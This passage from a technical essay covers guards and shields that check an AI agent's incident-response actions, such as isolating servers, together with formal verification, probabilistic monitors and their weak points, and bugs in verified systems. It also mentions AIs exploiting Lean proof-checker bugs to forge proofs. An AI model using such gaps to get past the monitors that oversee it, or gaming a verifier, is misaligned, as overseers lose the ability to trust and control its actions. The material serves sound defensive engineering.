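This works if everything that removes servers has to pass the same guard. The call isolate(4, 90, 60) passes, because ten servers are serving at minute 90 and six remain. When the maintenance team asks for another server at minute 120, the guard refuses until the isolation ends. If maintenance can't wait, the guard has to allow for it in advance:

n − k − u ≥ 6,

where u is 1 if maintenance will begin during the isolation and 0 otherwise. Now the guard blocks isolate(4, 90, 60), because 10 − 4 − 1 = 5. It still allows isolate(4, 90, 30), which ends as maintenance begins. If no other calls are running and no servers have crashed, it blocks exactly the settings outside the safe region.

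The capacity-reservation guard proved earlier does the same, but it keeps a list of bookings and doesn't check the servers' state. If one server has crashed, it still accepts isolate(4, 0, 30), which leaves only five serving. The new guard counts nine servers and blocks the call. But the new guard doesn't track when current isolations will end, so it blocks some calls that the bookings show to be safe. A team can combine the two by treating any server that is offline without a booking or scheduled maintenance as booked until it returns.

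The guard also has to count the servers in every subsystem the command affects. The S3 engineer meant to remove servers from one subsystem, but the command removed servers from two others, so a check on the intended subsystem alone might have passed. That is presumably why AWS's rule covers any subsystem.

Removing servers more slowly gives people time to notice a mistake, though it doesn't make an unsafe setting safe. If isolate took out one server every five minutes, an operator who reacted after six minutes would find two servers offline instead of four. But an attacker on the fourth server would have another 15 minutes.

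### From guards to shields

A guard only allows or blocks an action, while a shield can also choose what to do instead. It relies on a map C from states to permitted actions. For each state x, C(x) contains the actions that the system can take without risking a violation now or being forced into one later. If an agent proposes action a in state x, the shield passes on

- a, if a is in C(x);
- some other action from C(x), if it isn't.

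*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) calls a shield minimally intervening if it overrides an action only when that action could lead to a state from which the shield can't guarantee safety. If a safety property can be enforced, there is a largest valid map C, which contains every other valid one. For systems with finitely many states, the repeated shrinking described in the section on invariants computes this map.

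For the isolate template at minute 90, with every server healthy, the set C(x) contains "do nothing" and 210 of the 240 calls that could start then. It leaves out the other 30 because they would cut off four servers for more than 30 minutes.

Checking decisions at the moment of action predates the current interest in AI agents. The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, let a monitor check the decisions of an unverified controller. ModelPlex, published in 2016, generates such monitors automatically from a verified model and proves them correct. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex monitors check the system's behaviour against the model as well as the controller's decisions, because a proof about a model may not hold for a machine that behaves differently. In the model of isolate, for example, the number of servers changes only when an isolation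 or maintenance starts or ends. If the count drops from ten to eight without either, the monitor can report that the proof's assumptions no longer hold. Roderick Bloem and three colleagues introduced shields for discrete systems in 2015, and a 2018 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error.

### Reject, replace or project?

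Suppose the agent requests isolate(4, 90, 60), which would provide 240 server-minutes of isolation. The shield has to stop this request. A plain guard rejects it, but a shield can also substitute a safe action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes replacement, which substitutes any safe action, from projection, which substitutes the safe action closest to the original.

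| Method | What happens at minute 90 | Server-minutes of isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | nothing | 0 |
| Replace with a random permitted call | any of the 210 | 61 on average |
| Replace with a fixed fallback, here one server for an hour | isolate(1, 90, 60) | 60 |
| Project, with durations in minutes | isolate(3, 90, 60) | 180 |
| Project, with durations in hours | isolate(4, 90, 30) | 120 |

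The last two rows differ only in their units. Giving up one server changes the request by 1, while giving up half an hour changes it by 30 if the template measures time in minutes and by 0.5 if it uses hours. Units shouldn't decide how a company responds to an attack, so the designer has to choose the distance deliberately. Three servers for an hour is the better choice if the evidence against the fourth is weak, but a poor one if the attacker is on the fourth. Krasowski and colleagues point out that some actions may have no sensible distance between them. For instance, it is hard to say how far disabling an account is from isolating a server.

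Projection also considers only one step. The team could isolate four servers until minute 120 and then keep three of them offline for another half hour, which would provide 210 server-minutes without breaking the safety property. Corsi and colleagues use the nearest safe action in their shields, but note that it may not be best in the long run and that choosing the best correction is an open problem.

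A third approach in the survey, masking, offers the agent only permitted actions. Krasowski and colleagues compared all three approaches by using five learning algorithms to balance a pendulum and stabilize a small drone. All three kept the agents safe, and replacement gave the best performance on average. Those agents could learn how the shield behaved over many attempts, so the ranking may not apply to a language model that responds to a single incident.

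One advantage of language models is that they can read an explanation. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that blocks a tool call and tells the agent why, so the agent can try again. For isolate, the message could list the allowed options, which are four servers for 30 minutes or three for an hour. The agent is usually better placed to choose because it has seen the evidence about each server and the guard hasn't. But another request takes time, so the shield could isolate three servers while it waits.

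### When the system is partly unknown

The adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues, such as the one for the train with uncertain brakes, are conservative at first and allow more actions as measurements arrive. If a proposed action fails the check, the shield substitutes a fallback such as full braking.

Each new limit has a small chance of being wrong, so the shield has a budget for the total probability of failure, such as one in ten million per run. Every update uses up some of this budget, and when it runs out, the updates stop but the existing limits stay in force. An agent could also skew the limits, even by accident, by measuring the same quantity many times and keeping only the most favourable results. To prevent this, the component that selects measurements has no access to their values, and no measurement is reused in a later control cycle.

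Feng and colleagues trained agents with an adaptive shield, a fixed shield, or no shield. The scores are from tests after training, and higher is better.

| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Score, no shield | Score, adaptive shield | Score, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a single hill | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensors | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
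| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensors | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

No shielded agent crashed at any point. The unshielded aircraft still crashed an average of 25 times in 10,000 steps of testing, after it had finished learning. Adaptation recovered most of the performance lost with the fixed shield. In the bridge task, the robot needed adaptation to succeed, because it had no safe way across the river without updating its map.

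Running the shield added at most 15% to the training time. Most of the work came beforehand, when the designers had to prove 32 statements about their shields. The theorem prover handled 27 of these with little or no help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

### When the rules change

The safety property can change even when the system is well understood. A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it moves, and each one adds a place it must avoid. Corsi and colleagues divided the robot's surroundings into 400 cells, any of which might contain an obstacle. Preparing a shield for every arrangement of obstacles would mean solving 2⁴⁰⁰ problems, and computing a new shield after each step could take too long.

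They instead prepare one shield per cell in advance and combine the relevant ones at run time. The program first keeps only the actions that all of those shields permit. Such an action may still lead to a state in which the shields have no permitted action in common, so the program applies the same repeated shrinking to the combined map to remove these dead ends.

Preparation took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on how finely the model divided space. At run time, each step took on average between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Computing the shield from scratch took up to five times as long.

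A maintenance calendar can work the same way. If maintenance may fall in any of eight half-hour slots, there are 256 possible calendars, but a team needs only eight maps of permitted calls, one per slot. A call is permitted if it appears in the map for every slot in use.

Changing the rules while an action is under way is harder. Suppose the calendar is empty, the shield permits isolate(4, 90, 60), and at minute 100 somebody schedules maintenance for minute 120. The new shield can't continue safely unless it can cancel the isolation. The robot avoids this by treating everything beyond its sensors' range as an obstacle, and by keeping the old shield until the new one can take over safely. Doing the same for isolate would mean treating any time the calendar doesn't yet cover as possible maintenance, and delaying new maintenance until the current isolation ends. The robot's guarantee also depends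 on the obstacles not moving. In the simulations, the robot was always safe but sometimes got stuck.

### When the rules contain numbers

Classical shields work with true-or-false statements, such as "the robot turned left". Response templates need rules about numbers, for instance that four servers may go offline only if they return before the next maintenance. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2025) built shields for such rules in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*.

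In their main example, the environment supplies a number x at each step and the agent answers with a number y. There are two rules:

- If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9.
- If x is at least 10, y must be at most x.

Suppose x takes the values 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and the agent answers 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The first four answers are fine, so the shield leaves them alone. At the fifth step, the previous x, 5, requires y to be above 9, and the current x, 10, requires it to be at most 10. The only whole number that satisfies both is 10, so the shield changes 11 to 10.

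To build the shield, the program replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable and records which combinations are possible. It solves this simpler problem in advance. At run time, an arithmetic solver turns the result back into a number and can look for the safe number closest to the agent's choice. If the agent asked to isolate four servers for 60 minutes and maintenance was 30 minutes away, the solver would shorten the duration to 30 minutes.

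Rodríguez and colleagues tested their shields on 13 sets of rules from an earlier study. The shields took 0.157 milliseconds on average to produce an output, compared with 0.557 for the earlier method. Finding the closest safe value took about 0.17 milliseconds. The check therefore adds no noticeable delay when a language model takes seconds to choose a response.

### What can go wrong at run time

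The state may change between the check and the action. The booking guard avoids conflicts between requests by checking and booking in one step, but the count that a shield gets from a monitoring system may be a minute old. The shield therefore has to record the commands it has already sent and subtract their effects from the count.

The check also has to allow for changes the system didn't cause. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes shields designed for the longest possible delay, which permit only actions that are safe in every state the system could have reached since the last observation. In a driving simulator, the shields prevented collisions with another car in every situation tested. Longer delays made them brake earlier, often for dangers that never arose. Computing the shield for pedestrians took 0.8 seconds without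 a delay and 119 seconds with a delay of 1.5 seconds.

Old data similarly restricts isolate. If one server could have crashed since the last count, the guard has to subtract one more, so it can never permit four servers to be isolated, even when all ten are healthy.

Sensors can also be wrong. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that sensors can observe only imperfectly. If the count of healthy servers could be too high by at most e, the guard can subtract e from it. During an attack, the error may have no such limit, because a compromised server can report that it is healthy while it serves nobody. Counting servers from outside is safer, for example by checking which ones are answering customers' requests.

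A check may take too long. The guard for isolate compares a few numbers, but a check that simulates a large network could take minutes. Krasowski and colleagues regard a fallback prepared in advance as the only feasible option when there is no time to work out which actions are safe.

Finally, there may be no safe fallback. Doing nothing is usually safe for isolate, but if four servers are offline and a fifth crashes, the safety property fails whatever the shield does next. To tolerate one crash, a team has to require that seven servers be serving when an isolation starts, which lowers the limit from four to three.

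Some sets of rules leave no safe choice from the start. Suppose a second rule requires the shield to isolate every compromised server within ten minutes. If an attacker compromises five of the ten servers, isolating them leaves only five serving, but the first rule requires at least six. No shield can guarantee both rules, so the designer has to relax one. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) addresses how to explain why no shield exists for a given set of rules.

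### When the inputs are only probably right

Some checks depend on facts that no sensor can detect with certainty, such as whether a file contains personal data. A simple monitor treats a probability above a threshold as "yes" and one below it as "no", which discards information. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound on the probability that an action breaks the policy, and block the action if the bound is too high.

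In one of their examples, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, merges the result with file B, and is about to send it to another company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2. The tool that removes sensitive data fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 27.2%.

But they may not be independent. In the worst case, the tool fails only when file A is sensitive, and file B is sensitive only when A's data doesn't get through. The probability is then 10% + 20% = 30%. A monitor that blocks actions at 30% would stop the agent under the worst-case assumption but not under the assumption of independence.

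The gap can be much larger when a check relies on two tools agreeing. Suppose each of two monitoring tools wrongly reports a server as healthy 5% of the time. Both are wrong together 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent, but 5% of the time if the same network faults cause all their errors.

Calculating the exact worst case takes exponentially longer as the number of facts grows, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster method that may overestimate the risk but never underestimates it. They tested it with randomly generated probabilities on recorded tasks in which agents used command lines and other tools. The method blocked every action whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit, and fewer than 2% of its blocks were unnecessary. A method that assumed independence missed 30 to 40% of the risky actions on the command-line tasks. The new method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average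 for these agents, and 1.9 seconds on a set of harder problems.

The exact comparison was possible only for small cases. The method has two limits that matter for incident response. In long tasks, the upper bound can rise towards 100%, and the monitor then blocks everything or keeps asking a person for approval. The method also assumes that attackers can't make the classifiers fail more often, which is a strong assumption when the attacker writes some of the logs that the classifiers read.

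Other shields deal with uncertainty about how the system will respond. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) assume the probability of each response lies within a known range and give the agent a budget for the total risk. The shield permits a choice only if the remaining risk stays within the budget for the worst values in the range.

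Suppose the team accepts a 5% chance that at least one isolated server fails to rejoin during a day, and each isolated server fails to rejoin with a probability between 1% and 2%. Isolating two servers carries a risk of up to 3.96%, so the shield permits it. If both return, the remaining risk budget is about 1.1%, which is too small to isolate another server at a risk of up to 2%. If more data had shown that the probability was at most 1%, isolating the first two would have left a budget of 3.1%, enough to isolate another two.

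Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, their shield permits exactly the strategies that are safe for all probabilities in the range. When the range is estimated from data, the guarantee holds with the same confidence as the range. They also found that shields built from single best estimates could violate the safety requirement.

### Check live or prove in advance?

A proof done in advance adds no work during the incident. If a team has limited the isolate action to three servers and proved that one call at a time is safe, the template is safe under the model without checking a calendar or counting healthy servers. But the limit also prevents the template from isolating four servers when that would be safe. A live check allows this, and it can detect crashed servers that the model leaves out.

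Checking at the moment of action makes the response depend on the monitoring system, the calendar and the shield itself, all of which have to work during an attack. AWS had a similar dependency in 2017, when an outage disabled the tool for reporting it. If the guard can't get a count, it has to either refuse the isolation or allow it without one, and the team should decide which beforehand.

Even with a live check, someone still has to prove that the shield's map is correct, but the shield is usually much smaller than the agent.

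The delay after a refusal is the easiest drawback to overlook. For example, an agent might always ask for four servers for an hour. If the guard refuses and the agent holds out for the full request, it has to wait until minute 150, which is 45 minutes away on average and 89 at most. Passing the request to a person may not be much faster, judging by the simulation with human analysts described earlier.

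An attacker can also provoke refusals. If the attacker crashes four of the ten servers, the guard won't let the company isolate any of the remaining six, so the minimum-capacity rule protects the attacker's access to them. The guard can at least let the company isolate the crashed servers, since they aren't serving anyone. For the other six, the company has to decide whether it would rather fall below the minimum or leave a compromised machine online, and who may authorize an exception.

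Most refusals don't require such a choice. If all servers are healthy and no other isolation is running, isolating three servers for an hour is safe at any start time, so the shield can offer that immediately whenever it refuses four. The maintenance calendar is also available before the alarm, so the shield can notify the agent at minute 90 that four servers can be isolated for only 30 minutes. This saves the agent from losing time on a request that will fail.

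## When can a proved template still do harm?

A proof about the isolate template, whether done in advance or built into a guard, applies to a model of the system. Suppose a team adds a guard that accepts exactly the safe region computed earlier, so that four servers may go offline only if they return by minute 120 or leave at minute 150 or later. The proof is correct for one call at a time. The template can still cause an outage if the model differs from the running system, if the proved property leaves out a harm, or if an assumption stops being true after the proof.

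### The three gaps in the example

The model puts maintenance 120 minutes after minute 0. If minute 0 is midnight in London and the maintenance team starts at 2 a.m., this is wrong on the nights when the clocks change. In spring, British clocks jump from 1 a.m. to 2 a.m., so maintenance begins at minute 60. Because of this model gap, the guard accepts isolate(4, 30, 40), which ends at minute 70 and overlaps with maintenance for ten minutes, leaving only five servers serving.

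As an example of a property gap, suppose one of the ten servers holds the only copy of some customer records. A call to isolate(1, 0, 60) could leave nine servers serving and still make those records unreachable for an hour. The template takes only the number of servers to isolate, so if it picks them at random, isolating four will include the server with those records 40% of the time. The team could add a requirement that every record has a copy on at least one serving machine. Keeping five copies of each record on different servers would satisfy this, because the guard never lets more than four servers be offline. With fewer copies, the guard has to check which servers hold which records.

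An assumption gap opens later. Suppose the maintenance team adds a second period, from minute 200 to minute 220, and nobody updates the guard. The guard now accepts 2,925 unsafe settings, including isolate(4, 190, 30). The template hasn't changed, and the old proof still passes when rerun. Reading the live calendar would fix this, but other assumptions are harder to look up. If six servers were just enough for the company's traffic when the team chose that limit, and traffic has since grown by a quarter, the company now needs eight.

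Reviewers of verified software face similar questions. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists three that remain after the proofs: whether the specification is right, whether the team proved the right properties, and which assumptions the proofs rely on. That project's proofs show that the code computes the correct results, but they don't rule out side channels, such as a running time that reveals a secret key.

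### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such gaps in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi keep several servers in agreement about a sequence of commands. Chapar stores data on several servers and guarantees that users see related changes in the right order. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found 16 bugs.

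| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A check could never fail |
| Distributed protocols | 0 | – |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Most of its bugs were mismatches between the proof's model of the environment and the real environment. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a network protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang.

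Three of the bugs in Verdi depended on how far a server had fallen behind the others. After about 200 missed requests, the catch-up message was too big for the receiver's buffer, and the receiver crashed. At about 2,500, the sending server stopped responding to clients, and above 500,000 it ran out of stack memory. The proof did not limit any of these resources, and a test with a small backlog would have missed all three bugs.

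One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet. Its software executed each request only once, even if the request arrived twice, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, though they added a comment to make the omission clear.

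Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which is good evidence that verification works on the parts it covers. In one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users.

### What has changed since 2017

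More recently, ten AI agents used Lean, a programming language and proof checker, to write and verify a file-compression program called lean-zip. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent then ran the program about 106 million times on automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses, and a way to crash lean-zip's unverified archive reader. A 156-byte file with an absurdly large number in a size field was enough to trigger each bug, much like the packet length that crashed Cloudflare's routers in 2013.

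But verification has not always prevented vulnerabilities. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports thirteen in two partly verified cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof. In *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi also found that the tool that translates libcrux's code into a form suitable for proofs can change the code's behaviour, so the proof may apply to a slightly different program.

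*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) is a developer's account of libcrux and an older library, HACL*. In HACL*'s nine years of use, its team twice found errors in the specifications, but bugs in unverified connecting code were more common. Bhargavan wrote in February that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Kobeissi disputes that in a paper last revised in June.

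Proof checkers have also become a more serious concern. The critical tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were all outside the part that does the reasoning, but in August 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) described an error in Lean's kernel, the core that checks each step of a proof. Somebody had used it to publish a forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and a separately written checker accepted the forgery too. The exploit required a specially built program, so an honest mistake would be unlikely to trigger it. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, said "this is going to keep happening" because AIs are good at exploiting such bugs.

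A month later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another way to prove false statements in Lean. For one text operation, Lean's logical definition gave an empty result but its compiled code gave a non-empty one, which was enough to derive a contradiction. This forgery was easier to spot because Lean listed trust in the compiler among the proof's assumptions. Developers fixed both bugs within days, but a team that lets an AI write a template's proof should recheck old proofs after such a fix.

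### Testing the specification

A wrong specification can make a proof vacuous. If somebody swaps the start and end of maintenance, so that it runs from minute 150 to minute 120, no minute lies in that period. A verifier would then prove that all 57,600 settings are safe, even without a guard. The proof about an empty list of tool calls in the PocketFlow case is vacuous in the same way. The team can catch this error by having the verifier try to prove that maintenance never happens. If that proof succeeds, the model is wrong.

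*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general check, which adds a plainly false statement at the end of a proof. If the verifier accepts the statement, the assumptions contradict each other. A rejection doesn't prove that the assumptions are consistent, because the verifier can miss a contradiction.

*IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, cites a verified program for handling money on a blockchain. In 2022, Notional Finance found a flaw in it that allowed double spending, which the proof could miss because part of the specification was vacuous. IronSpec flags results that a specification leaves unrestricted and helps developers write small proofs about particular cases. For isolate, such proofs could confirm that the guard accepts isolate(4, 90, 30) and rejects isolate(4, 90, 31). Together with a form of mutation testing, these methods uncovered ten specification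 bugs in six real verified systems, with at least one in each.

Mutation testing makes deliberate changes to a program, and verification should then fail. If it doesn't, the specification may be missing a requirement. Here is how it would work on the version of isolate that allows at most three servers and one call at a time:

| Deliberate change | Does the proof still pass? | Missing requirement |
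|---|---|---|
| Isolate one server more than requested | No | – |
| Never reconnect the servers | Yes | Servers must return on time |
| Isolate healthy servers instead of compromised ones | Yes | The right servers must go offline |
| Do nothing | Yes | The template must isolate something |

The team might accept some of these omissions, but it should know about them. The second is easy to overlook because six servers remain during maintenance even if the other three never come back.

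In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) made such changes to 794 programs. They examined 284 of the changed programs that still passed verification and found five weak specifications. Much of the work is sorting out harmless changes, because a changed program may behave exactly like the original. Silva and colleagues reduce that work by looking for an input on which the two programs give different results. One function was meant to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative. A version that always returned 0 passed, although the right answer for one input was 462.

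In one group of benchmark programs, Silva and colleagues showed that 70.2% of the specifications labelled "strong" were weak, meaning that they allowed more than one result for the same input. That share doesn't carry over to response templates, because an envelope deliberately allows many actions and would count as weak by this definition even if it contained no mistakes. A more relevant measure is how many dangerous changes a specification catches. Cordy, Lazreg and colleagues found in *Towards Strengthening Formal Specifications with Mutation Model Checking* that the existing specifications in two case studies caught only 40% and 60% of randomly changed models.

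Writing a specification can also expose mistakes before anybody tests it. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that the project found missing safety warnings and documentation that described functions incorrectly, but no new memory-safety vulnerabilities.

### Comparing the model with the system

A conformance test runs the real system and compares its behaviour with the model's prediction, so it can reveal a problem even when the safety property holds. For example, the model predicts that isolate(3, 60, 30) brings the group back to ten servers at minute 90. If a test shows only seven until minute 93, nothing unsafe has happened, but the model is wrong about how fast servers return. This error matters for settings such as isolate(4, 90, 30), which leave no spare time before maintenance.

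Fonseca and colleagues built tests of this kind for the shim layer. Their tools duplicate and reorder messages, interrupt disk writes and produce occasional system errors. Combined with tests of the specifications and verification tools, these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The researchers designed the tests after finding those bugs, so the detection rate for new bugs could be lower. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, reports finding bugs in several implementations of Raft, the protocol Verdi uses, even though Raft has a formal specification.

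There is less evidence that monitoring assumptions helps. Fonseca and colleagues recommend watching memory use to catch problems like Verdi's stack overflow, which their tests missed, but they didn't measure how well this works. For isolate, a monitor could record how long servers take to return and how much traffic each one carries, and warn the team when either exceeds the value used in the proof.

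A team also has to repeat the proof when anything it depends on changes. Bhargavan's group reruns all proofs before accepting any change to its code. This catches code changes that break a proof, but it wouldn't have caught the second maintenance period, because the code stayed the same. The calendar therefore has to be an input to the proof, so that a new entry triggers another run.

Extending the parameter range, for example by raising the longest isolation from 60 to 90 minutes, also requires a new proof. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes proofs that cover inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and anyone who wants a higher limit has to regenerate the specification and repeat the proof. Each run should also include a claim known to be false, such as "at least nine servers are always serving". If the verifier accepts it, something is wrong with the setup. Simple tests like this detected the IronFleet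 tool that reported success after a crash.

### Limiting the damage of an unknown mistake

Staged rollout protects against errors that nobody anticipated. A company applies a change to a small part of its system and extends it further only if nothing goes wrong. Automatic rollback reverses the change if measurements such as the error rate get worse.

Cloudflare already released new software in stages, starting with its employees and then customers on free plans. But changes to settings could reach 90% of its servers within seconds, and two such changes caused the outages of November and December 2025. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) announced a plan, "Fail Small", to put changes to settings through the same stages as new software.

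Cloudflare had finished the work by May 2026, according to its *Code Orange* (2026). A new tool called Snapstone packages changes to settings, releases them gradually and can reverse them automatically. If a service can't read its new settings, it keeps the last ones that worked. If there are none, the service either lets traffic through or stops it, depending on which the engineers judged less harmful. Cloudflare expects that the change behind the November outage would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it, but it hasn't published figures comparing outages before and after the project.

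A Cloudflare outage on 20 February 2026, during the Fail Small project, provides some evidence. As part of that project, engineers had automated the removal of customers' internet address ranges (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). The new program was meant to request only the ranges awaiting deletion, but it left the parameter that selects them empty. The server treated this as a request for every range, and the program started deleting them.

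An engineer stopped the program after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 ranges. It worked through the list gradually, which prevented most of the damage. About 300 ranges had also lost their settings, and the last ones came back more than five hours after the outage began because the system for quick rollback wasn't ready. Cloudflare now plans a circuit breaker that stops changes when they happen too fast or affect too much at once.

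The trigger was an empty field, an unusual parameter value that had the widest possible effect, just as a missing duration in OpenC2 means forever. An interface for isolate should reject an empty value instead of assigning it a default meaning.

### When a response can't wait

A company that wants to isolate servers in 100 groups like the one in the example could start with one group, add nine after ten minutes, and add the other 90 after another ten. A mistake that becomes visible within the first ten minutes would then affect one group instead of 100. But the last groups would respond 20 minutes after the first. If a worm, a program that copies itself between machines, doubles the number of infected machines every five minutes, there will be 16 times as many by then.

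With stages of one minute, the number would grow by only about a third, but the company would catch only mistakes that show up within a minute. It would have caught the December 2025 error, but it might not catch an overlap with the forgotten second maintenance period. If the first group runs isolate(4, 175, 30), even the slower schedule reaches all 100 groups by minute 195. When maintenance begins at minute 200, every group drops to five servers.

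Cloudflare considers instant changes "rarely necessary" and now releases settings changes gradually "in most cases". Security emergencies are the most likely exceptions. The change that caused the December outage was part of an urgent response to the React vulnerability.

Templates let a team do some of the staging before an attack. The team can release the code and the guard gradually and try a brief one-server isolation in each group, so that only the parameter values are new in an emergency. Those values still need to be staged too. CrowdStrike's template type had been in use for months before new values made it crash, and the program that checked those values was built on the same mistaken assumption that there would be 21 inputs.

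Automatic rollback also needs care. Isolating servers reduces capacity, so responses to customers may slow down even when the template works correctly. A rollback rule that treats the slowdown as a failure would reconnect the compromised servers, and an attacker could trigger it by causing errors. The rule for isolate should therefore reconnect only servers that show no sign of compromise, or leave the decision to a person. Rollback can't undo actions such as wiping a disk, so it is especially important to try these on a small number of machines first.

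A team can also let small actions run everywhere at once and run larger ones in stages. Isolating two servers per group leaves eight, so each group could lose two more for reasons the model doesn't cover and still have six. Isolating four leaves only six, with no margin for further losses.
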